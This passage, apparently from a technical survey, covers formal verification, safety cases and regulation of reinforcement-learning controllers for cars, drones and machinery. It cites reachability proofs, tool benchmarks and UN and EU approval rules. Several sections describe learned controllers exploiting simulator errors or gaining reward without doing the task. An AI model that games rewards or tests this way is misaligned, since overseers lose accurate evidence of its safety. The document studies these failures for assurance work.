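Tran and colleagues checked this model against the CARLA simulator, not a real car. The simulated car's full braking averages 12.5 m/s², about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary road tyres can usually deliver. From 26 metres per second, the simulated car can stop in 27 metres, while a car that can brake at only 6 m/s² on a wet road needs 56 metres.

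Like a run-time monitor, the proof relies on the sensors to detect the obstacle and measure distance and speed correctly. It also doesn't cover a moving obstacle.

The proof covers the speeds in the table for only 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds, while the example stop took 8.5 seconds. The requirement partly makes up for this, because a car that meets it at step 50 could still stop by braking fully, but the proof doesn't show that the network would do so. Engineers could extend the proof by showing that every state at step 50 lies in a region already proved safe, and repeating this until the car stops. This method would fail in the last 10 metres, where the example car stopped, because the researchers left that stretch out of the analysis.

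Finally, the requirement concerns only the obstacle ahead. A controller could meet it by braking hard much too early, which would endanger a driver following closely.

### Why DDPG drops out of the proof

The analysis uses only the actor's fixed weights and the vehicle model, not the critic, replay buffer or exploration noise. If PPO had produced the same weights, the proof would be identical. Similarly, the number of random tests required for a frozen policy doesn't depend on how it was trained. Retraining invalidates the proof, but rechecking one set of starting states takes minutes.

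With SAC or PPO, engineers would also have to switch off the policy's randomness before installation or include every possible action in the analysis.

Some properties of the trained network do affect how hard it is to verify. Size is one of them. Tran and colleagues also tested four networks that keep a safe distance from a car that suddenly slows down. They divided the lead car's starting positions into ten ranges:

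| Hidden units | Ranges proved safe | Time per range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 of 10 | about 4 minutes |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | about 5 minutes |
| 140 | 7 of 10 | 7 to 10 minutes |
| 200 | 5 of 10 | 29 to 64 minutes |

Random simulations found no violations in these ranges, so the larger networks may have been safe but too difficult to verify.

How sharply the network reacts to small changes in its input also matters, and training can influence this. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) modifies DDPG so that each update considers a small set of states around the recorded one. The program computes all the actions the actor could take in that set and penalises the actor if they differ widely. The resulting controllers could pass verification with input errors up to nine times as large as controllers from standard RL could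 tolerate.

A yearly competition for verification tools includes a direct comparison. Two controllers steer a simulated robot around an obstacle, and both have two hidden layers of 64 units. One learned by standard RL and the other by a set-based method like that of Wendl and colleagues. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these times for proving each one safe:

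| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | not proved | 33 seconds |

A developer who wants a proof should therefore care more about whether training encourages smooth behaviour than about whether it reuses old data.

### What current tools can handle

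The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is the same car-following task, with a network the size of the 100-unit one. In 2019, Tran and colleagues needed about 51 minutes to cover all ten ranges. Three of the 2026 tools covered them in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, although on different hardware. (The fourth, immrax, was faster still, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of ten times a second.)

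The tools have become faster, but the size of the systems has grown more slowly. No network in the competition has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The largest system proved safe is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with 192 hidden units. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there within a five-second test. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range of each variable was 100 times narrower.

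The spacecraft docking benchmark remains unsolved, although it has only four state variables. Its controller was trained by RL, has 512 hidden units, and must obey the same speed limit as the craft in Hamilton and colleagues' monitor study. Simulations suggest that it obeys the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit, which depends nonlinearly on speed and distance. JuliaReach could prove the controller safe only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

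In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat all the steps of a run as a single calculation to preserve the relationships between steps, and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Their program produced results for 10 of 12 problems from the 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed the reachable states for the four systems that violate their requirements. None of the six programs they ran, including their own, could verify the quadrotor or the docking craft in these tests, which update the physics in discrete steps.

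The number of state variables is a basic obstacle. Splitting each of the quadrotor's 12 variables in half gives 4,096 pieces. A Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, so its joint angles, body position and their speeds come to about 70 variables. Halving each would give about $10^{21}$ pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to limit this growth by also working backwards.

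### Braking from camera images

A camera adds another difficulty because nobody can specify every image a car might see from 40 metres away. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the camera with a second network that generates small images from the distance to the obstacle and four numbers that vary the scene. They combined this generator, the braking controller and the physics into one large network and analysed it.

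The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With the controller running 20 times a second, simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the other cells safe, not even those where the car was far away and barely moving. The car moves so little in one step that rounding its position to whole cells can make it appear a full cell closer each time. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

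Running the controller only five times a second reduced the undecided cells to about 350, because fewer steps mean less rounding. However, the brake became slightly worse, with collisions from 4.4 per cent more cells. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a controller that performs better and one they can prove safe.

At ten decisions a second, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours for one controller and about 3,600 for a larger one with attention layers. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so a real photograph with glare or an unusual vehicle could still cause a failure.

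### Learning a certificate with the controller

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, but a certificate can cover unlimited time because it is a function whose value shows that the system is always moving in the right direction. A common type, the Lyapunov function, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target.

For the tiny braking network, a suitable function is $V(v)=v-4$, the amount by which the car's speed exceeds 4 metres per second. For speeds from 6 to 12, the value one second later is $0.5v-3$, which is less than half of $V(v)$. For speeds from 4 to 6, it is zero. The excess speed therefore at least halves every second, and a car that starts between 4 and 12 metres per second never exceeds 12. Checking a single step over that whole range is enough to prove this.

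For more complicated systems, researchers train a second network to represent the certificate, often together with the controller. A verifier searches for a state where the certificate's value fails to fall. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and tries again. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) simplifies the check by building the certificate so that it is always positive away from the target, so the verifier only has to check that the value falls.

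These methods usually start from known equations of motion. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first learns the equations from recorded data, so any proof also depends on the accuracy of the learned model. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for systems with random disturbances, including one with three state variables and chaotic motion.

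Certificates have the same problem with scale as reachability analysis. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested its method on six simulated systems and reports that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses large groups of connected systems and reports finding no earlier certified neural controllers that guarantee cooperative safety and stability for them.

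*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates and automated provers to check them. The language model does not need to be reliable, because the prover rejects any certificate that fails the check.

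## Safety cases and approval rules for learned controllers

A proof, a run-time monitor and a clean test record each cover only part of what can go wrong with a machine. Whoever approves the machine has to judge all the evidence together, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case for an RL controller. It is named after AMLAS, an earlier method for supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

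### From hazard to requirement

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal while staying out of eight zones that could damage its cargo and avoiding an obstacle that would wreck it. Its sensors supply 48 distance readings. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

AMLAS-RL has six stages, and the first identifies hazards. In a structured review called HAZOP, the engineers find that about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones would put the cargo at substantial risk. They also note that a damaged vehicle endangers the people who recover it. This leads to three requirements:

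- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

In the second stage, engineers translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component. For an object detector, they would have to work out how many missed objects the whole system can tolerate. Here the requirements stay the same because the controller makes every driving decision.

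The third stage produces plans for training and testing. In the fourth, the developers design a reward and train the controller, in this case with DDPG for 500 episodes. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. The reward doesn't reflect the limit of 20 steps, since the 21st step only raises the penalty from 2 points to 2.1.

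In the fifth stage, a separate team verifies the controller using a plan that the developers haven't seen. The sixth stage checks it inside the complete delivery system, where new problems can appear. For example, a vehicle that always drives in reverse might reach its goal but damage the goods.

### A weakness that random tests missed

| | Required | Developers' tests | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
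|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The controller passed the developers' tests and the random verification tests, but it failed to meet the first two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage, so the example ends without an approved controller. This is a point in the method's favour, because the separate team found a weakness that the developers' tests had not revealed.

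The 60.8 per cent success rate in 500 trials is weaker evidence of passing than it looks. A vehicle with a true success rate of only 58 per cent would do at least that well about one time in nine. The verification team also ran 5,000 further trials to build a simplified probability model of a mission. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome in such a model, then gave a success rate of 60.4 per cent. With a measured rate that close to the limit, it would take about 40,000 trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 60 per cent.

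The second requirement is a limit on each mission, but the table gives an average. If the vehicle spent 50 steps in the unsafe zones on 30 per cent of missions and one step on the rest, the average would be 15.7. The vehicle would appear to meet the requirement while putting the cargo at risk in almost a third of its deliveries.

Two of the published formulas also contain errors. The reward subtracts a cost that is already negative, which would turn the penalties into bonuses. The formal version of the first requirement requires a collision, not an arrival, in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions. But a model checker tests whatever formula it is given, so an assessor should compare the formulas in the code with the written requirements.

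### Where the data stage fits badly

For supervised learning, the third stage of AMLAS is to check, before training, that the training data is relevant to the real task, accurate, balanced and complete. A weather predictor, for instance, needs about as many examples from January as from July.

An RL developer has no such data set to check, because the agent generates its data as it learns. Imrie and colleagues apply the four properties mainly to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated sensors should match the real ones, the physics should be accurate, and the simulator should cover the operating conditions. The engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of data sets.

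This works for everything the plan controls, such as where episodes start. But the policy controls where they go next, and the reward shapes the policy. Suppose developers raise the collision penalty from 10 to 100. The vehicle may learn to stay much further from the obstacle, so later episodes contain fewer close encounters. This changes the balance of the data without any change to the training plan. Something similar could explain why the vehicle struggled near the obstacle, though the experiment didn't test this.

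Developers design the reward in the fourth stage, but it affects the data properties they were supposed to settle in the third. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it for future work.

In off-policy training, the data a controller learns from also depends on the replay buffer, not just the training plan. The paper doesn't discuss this, even though its controller uses DDPG. Five hundred episodes of at most 500 steps produce at most 250,000 transitions. A buffer that holds a million transitions would keep them all, including the early collisions, while one that holds 50,000 would end up with only the last 100 episodes if each ran the full 500 steps. Two developers could therefore follow the same plan with the same reward and still train on quite different data.

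### What an off-policy developer should record

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes that applicants submit the files that define the policy. Depending on the method, these include the actor, the critic, the training settings and the data in the replay buffer.

The final buffer isn't enough to reconstruct the training. No published rule among those discussed here asks for the following records, but the way off-policy methods work suggests that an assessor would need them:

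- every transition collected, including those that the program later deleted from the buffer
- the source of each transition, such as a particular version of the policy, a human operator or a safety monitor
- the versions of the simulator and the reward function at the time
- the rule for drawing transitions from the buffer, and the replay ratio
- the seed of every training run, including the runs that the developer rejected

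The simulator version matters because data from a faulty simulator can stay in the replay buffer after the fault is fixed. Suppose developers discover after 300 episodes that the simulated floor has too much grip, correct it, and continue to episode 500. PPO's next batch would contain only data from the corrected simulator. If the episodes were equally long, a DDPG buffer large enough to hold all 500 would still have 60 per cent of its data from the faulty one at the end. Similarly, if the developers raise the collision penalty halfway through training, the old collisions keep the old penalty unless the program recalculates it.

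These records can take up little storage. One transition from the delivery vehicle consists of 99 numbers: 48 readings before the action, two wheel speeds, a reward and 48 readings afterwards. At four bytes per number, 250,000 transitions take up about 99 megabytes. Camera images would need far more space.

An assessor could use the log to count how often the vehicle was within 0.3 metres of the obstacle during training, and to choose test conditions that the training hardly covered. The assessor can't use it to estimate the final policy's failure rate, because older policies generated most of the data. A developer who trains on-policy with PPO needs a similar log, but has to save it deliberately because PPO discards each batch.

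### Seventeen questions about a drone

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a conventional safety case can reinforce bias, because its writer starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. Their framework, SAFE-RL, consists of 17 questions, whereas AMLAS-RL uses stages. The questions are grouped under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Each answer needs evidence.

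Three specialists tried it on their own projects. One worked on keeping small drones apart and away from obstacles, and another on saving battery power and planning routes for small drones. The third worked on small ground vehicles, although the paper's abstract describes all three applications as drones.

One question asks whether the system can detect situations outside its training. The obstacle-avoidance specialist proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance of each new observation $x$ from the training data:

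$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training observation and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary together. For a single measurement, $d$ is how many standard deviations it lies from the average.

With off-policy training, it isn't obvious which data should define the average that an alarm uses to detect unusual states. Suppose the finished policy keeps a drone 5 metres from obstacles on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, while the replay buffer, which also contains clumsy early flights, has an average of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 2. A drone 1 metre from an obstacle is then four standard deviations from the policy's average but only 1.5 from the buffer's, so an alarm based on the buffer probably wouldn't go off. That would be reasonable if the policy had learned to recover from such positions, but their presence in the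 buffer doesn't prove that it has.

The route-planning specialist had no complete answer to the same question and assumed that the drone would already have some anomaly detection. That response is useful to the developer because it exposes missing work, but it would not be evidence in a safety case. SAFE-RL has no equivalent of the delivery vehicle's numerical limits and test results, so it works better as a way to find gaps than as a basis for approval. AMLAS-RL requires more, but it also leaves the developer to decide how many trials are enough.

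### The UN rules on automated driving

For road vehicles, the safety case is becoming part of the law. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first global rules for vehicles that perform the entire driving task. There are two parallel texts, because countries cooperate on vehicle standards under two agreements:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
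|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | a template that each country decides how to adopt |
| Position in early December 2026 | not yet in force | established on 24 June 2026 |

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report on the global regulation in *ADS* (2026). Twelve parties voted for the regulation, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, and three abstained.

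Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to do so. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

Both texts apply within a stated operational design domain and cover cars that still need a person to take over in some situations. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To do so, they need a safety management system and a safety case. The safety management system is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement, and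 auditors examine it.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance figure, which leaves the manufacturer to say how often a competent and careful driver crashes. National statistics set too low a standard because they include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers cause deaths at half the average American rate, the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated double to 550 million.

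No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so the rules combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, writes that no single method is sufficient. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance that would let assessors run these tests in simulation and choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An assessor could then start a vehicle from a difficult position, as the verification team did with the delivery vehicle.

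Under the same proposals, manufacturers could measure coverage by operating conditions, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, with the warning that none of these is enough by itself. For tests of the vehicle's fallback response, the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and instead encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but a justification without a confidence bound can make a small test look stronger than it is.

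### Watching the vehicles after approval

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report serious events, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. These measures can reveal faults too rare to show up in any test, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

Near misses could give an earlier warning. A European Commission study in GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 document list covers 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large collection of driving records. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

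Because crashes are rare, even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, and the indicator flags 80 per cent of those stretches and 20 per cent of the others. Only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 would end in a crash. The indicator would be more useful for comparing two versions of a controller over many thousands of kilometres. Even then, a learned controller might follow closely but brake reliably, or keep its distance but fail in some other way, so the relationship between near misses and crashes needs checking for each system.

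### When a simulator is good enough

UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. For a controller trained by RL, meeting these criteria is harder than showing that the simulator reproduces ordinary driving, because training can lead the controller to exploit the simulator's errors.

Suppose a simulated car can brake at 8 m/s² on a wet road, but the real car can brake at only 6 m/s². Engineers compare the simulator with recordings of human drivers, who see an obstacle early and take 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. That requires braking at 4 m/s², which both cars can do, so the simulator matches the recordings. An RL policy that earns more reward for arriving sooner might start braking 28 metres from the obstacle. The simulated car would stop with 3 metres to spare, but the real car would hit the obstacle at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

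The comparison therefore has to include the manoeuvres that the trained policy makes, and engineers have to repeat it if a new version drives differently. The risk doesn't depend on whether the developer used PPO or SAC, since both maximise reward in the simulator. Testing in a second simulator, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did with the policy they trained in GigaFlow, can help if the second simulator doesn't have the same error.

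### Whether the UN rules address training

Gardner describes the global regulation as technology-neutral and performance-based. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists six groups of provisions in the draft: driving performance, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, test environments, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. None of the groups is specifically for training, and neither account mentions a requirement to use or avoid a particular learning method.

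The draft contained a statement on AI, and the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed a clarification in *ADS* (2025). An authority can probably also ask about training when it audits the safety management system, because that system covers development. A manufacturer might then have to explain its reward function or replay buffer, though the accounts by NHTSA and Gardner don't list either as required.

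More specific provisions may follow. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Japan is concerned, among other things, that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. It suggested that the group identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements before drafting amendments.

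A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles generally. According to the proposal that led to it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. By mid-2026, the group had compiled definitions, use cases and draft questions but had not finished its reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026).

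### Factory machines and aircraft

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) has specific rules for learning systems. It was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can't themselves certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An independent body must assess these components, as well as any such systems built into a machine.

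The list doesn't distinguish RL from other kinds of machine learning, or off-policy from on-policy training. The first test is whether the learned part performs a safety function. A network that decides when a robot arm must stop for a person would count, but one that only inserts memory cards might not if a conventional system limits the arm's force and stops it near people. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions out of the learned controller.

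The term "self-evolving" is less clear. It plainly covers a controller that keeps learning in the factory, but people can disagree about whether it covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. Both kinds of controller can have the same faults on the day of delivery.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covered only supervised learning in the guidance it published in early 2023 and planned to address RL later. EASA's second version, in 2024, added unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled examples, but still left out RL. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International limited the first version of their planned joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to supervised models trained before installation.

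This order makes sense because much of the guidance concerns showing that the training data represent the aircraft's operating conditions. RL developers have difficulty showing this, as they do in the third stage of AMLAS-RL. Being outside the guidance leaves an applicant with no agreed way to show that an RL controller complies, but it doesn't make the controller illegal.

Ribeiro and colleagues propose rules to fill this gap, with four levels that depend on how dangerous a failure would be and how much authority the system has. At the lowest level, the applicant demonstrates successful cases. At the two highest, the applicant must limit any neural network to combinations of states and actions that have already been tested. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for most robots. For example, dividing each of the delivery vehicle's 48 readings into just ten ranges gives $10^{48}$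 combinations. The applicant would need a way to argue that results from tested states also hold in similar ones, such as the reachability proofs that Tran and colleagues used for their emergency brake.

### Retraining and learning after approval

These rules differ most in what happens when the controller changes.

| Rules or proposal | The developer retrains the controller | The machine keeps learning in use |
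|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle rules | a new version of approved AI software needs approval, in the view of the UN working party in 2022 | by the same reasoning, each learned change would be a new version |
| EU Machinery Regulation, 2023 text | the manufacturer must tell the independent body about changes that could affect compliance | allowed within limits set in the risk assessment |
| EASA guidance, 2023 and 2024 | RL not covered | RL not covered |
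| Ribeiro and colleagues' proposal | new certification at the two highest levels | any change means new certification at the highest level |

The first row comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reports that the carmakers' representative agreed with the working party. In May 2026 the group behind the new driving rules still listed system updates, and the thresholds for them, among the subjects for later work.

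The Machinery Regulation is the most open to learning in use. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer has to consider how the machine's behaviour might evolve, and the machine may not change its own settings during a learning phase if this could create a hazard. For a robot arm, the manufacturer could let the policy learn freely below a fixed force limit which, like the one in HIL-SERL, applies regardless of what the policy has learned. Such limits are much harder to set for a car, because the same steering command can be safe on one road and fatal on another.

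Ribeiro and colleagues treat a retrained model as a new model, since retraining can change every weight in the network. Experiments by Hussing and colleagues support this, because controllers that differed only in their seed moved in clearly different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues make an exception at the second-highest level for extra training that adds new situations without altering existing behaviour. This exception would be difficult to use, because the applicant would have to show that changing the shared weights left the old behaviour intact.

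Requiring full approval for every update also reduces safety, because vehicles with a known fault stay on the road while the manufacturer waits. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities approve a company's system for managing AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that they would not have to approve each model update again (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

This relies heavily on the company's own tests. Suppose that each monthly update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that those tests miss. Over five years, the chance of at least one such fault is

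$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$$

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but small risks add up when updates are frequent. An authority could reduce them by running simulated tests that the manufacturer never sees on every update. It would have to replace these tests regularly, so that a company can't pass by luck after many submissions. It could then require full approval for changes to the reward, the sensors or the operational design domain.

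### Neutral rules or rules for learning systems

Supporters of technology-neutral rules can point out that a fault puts a pedestrian at equal risk whether it came from a programmer or a training run. A limit on failures also stays valid when methods change, whereas a rule written around DDPG in 2015 would already be out of date.

Rules about training methods can also exclude good controllers. At the UN meeting in 2022, the motoring federation FIA said it preferred supervised learning, which it called a conservative position. If regulators made that preference law, they would reject every RL controller, even one that failed less often than its supervised competitor. The industry groups CLEPA and OICA said in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that the existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers were then using it.

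The argument for rules specific to learned controllers is that neutral rules assume evidence that manufacturers may not be able to provide for these controllers. Under proposed guidance for the UN regulation, manufacturers should find the root cause of any collision during road or confirmatory testing. Engineers can often trace a collision to a few lines of ordinary code and show that they have corrected them, but with an end-to-end network they may be able to show only that the retrained version no longer crashes in the same scenario. An authority that applies the same wording to both will get much weaker evidence that the network's fault has been fixed.

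Learning systems also fail in ways that a neutral checklist may not cover, such as exploiting a simulator error, gaining reward without doing the task, or changing behaviour unrelated to an update's purpose. An auditor who has never seen these faults might not ask about them, and a safety case that omits them can still look complete.

These arguments concern different parts of the rules. The acceptable failure rate, and the number of random tests needed to demonstrate it, can be the same for every technology. But learned controllers need their own records and checks, because hand-written code has no reward function, rejected seeds or replay buffer. Regulators still have little reason to treat off-policy training as a separate risk category. They could ask every RL developer where the training data came from and how training used it, and off-policy developers would have more to report.

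The UN group on AI could include such questions in its reference document. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the group received a one-year extension and plans to submit the document in June 2027, about five months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.
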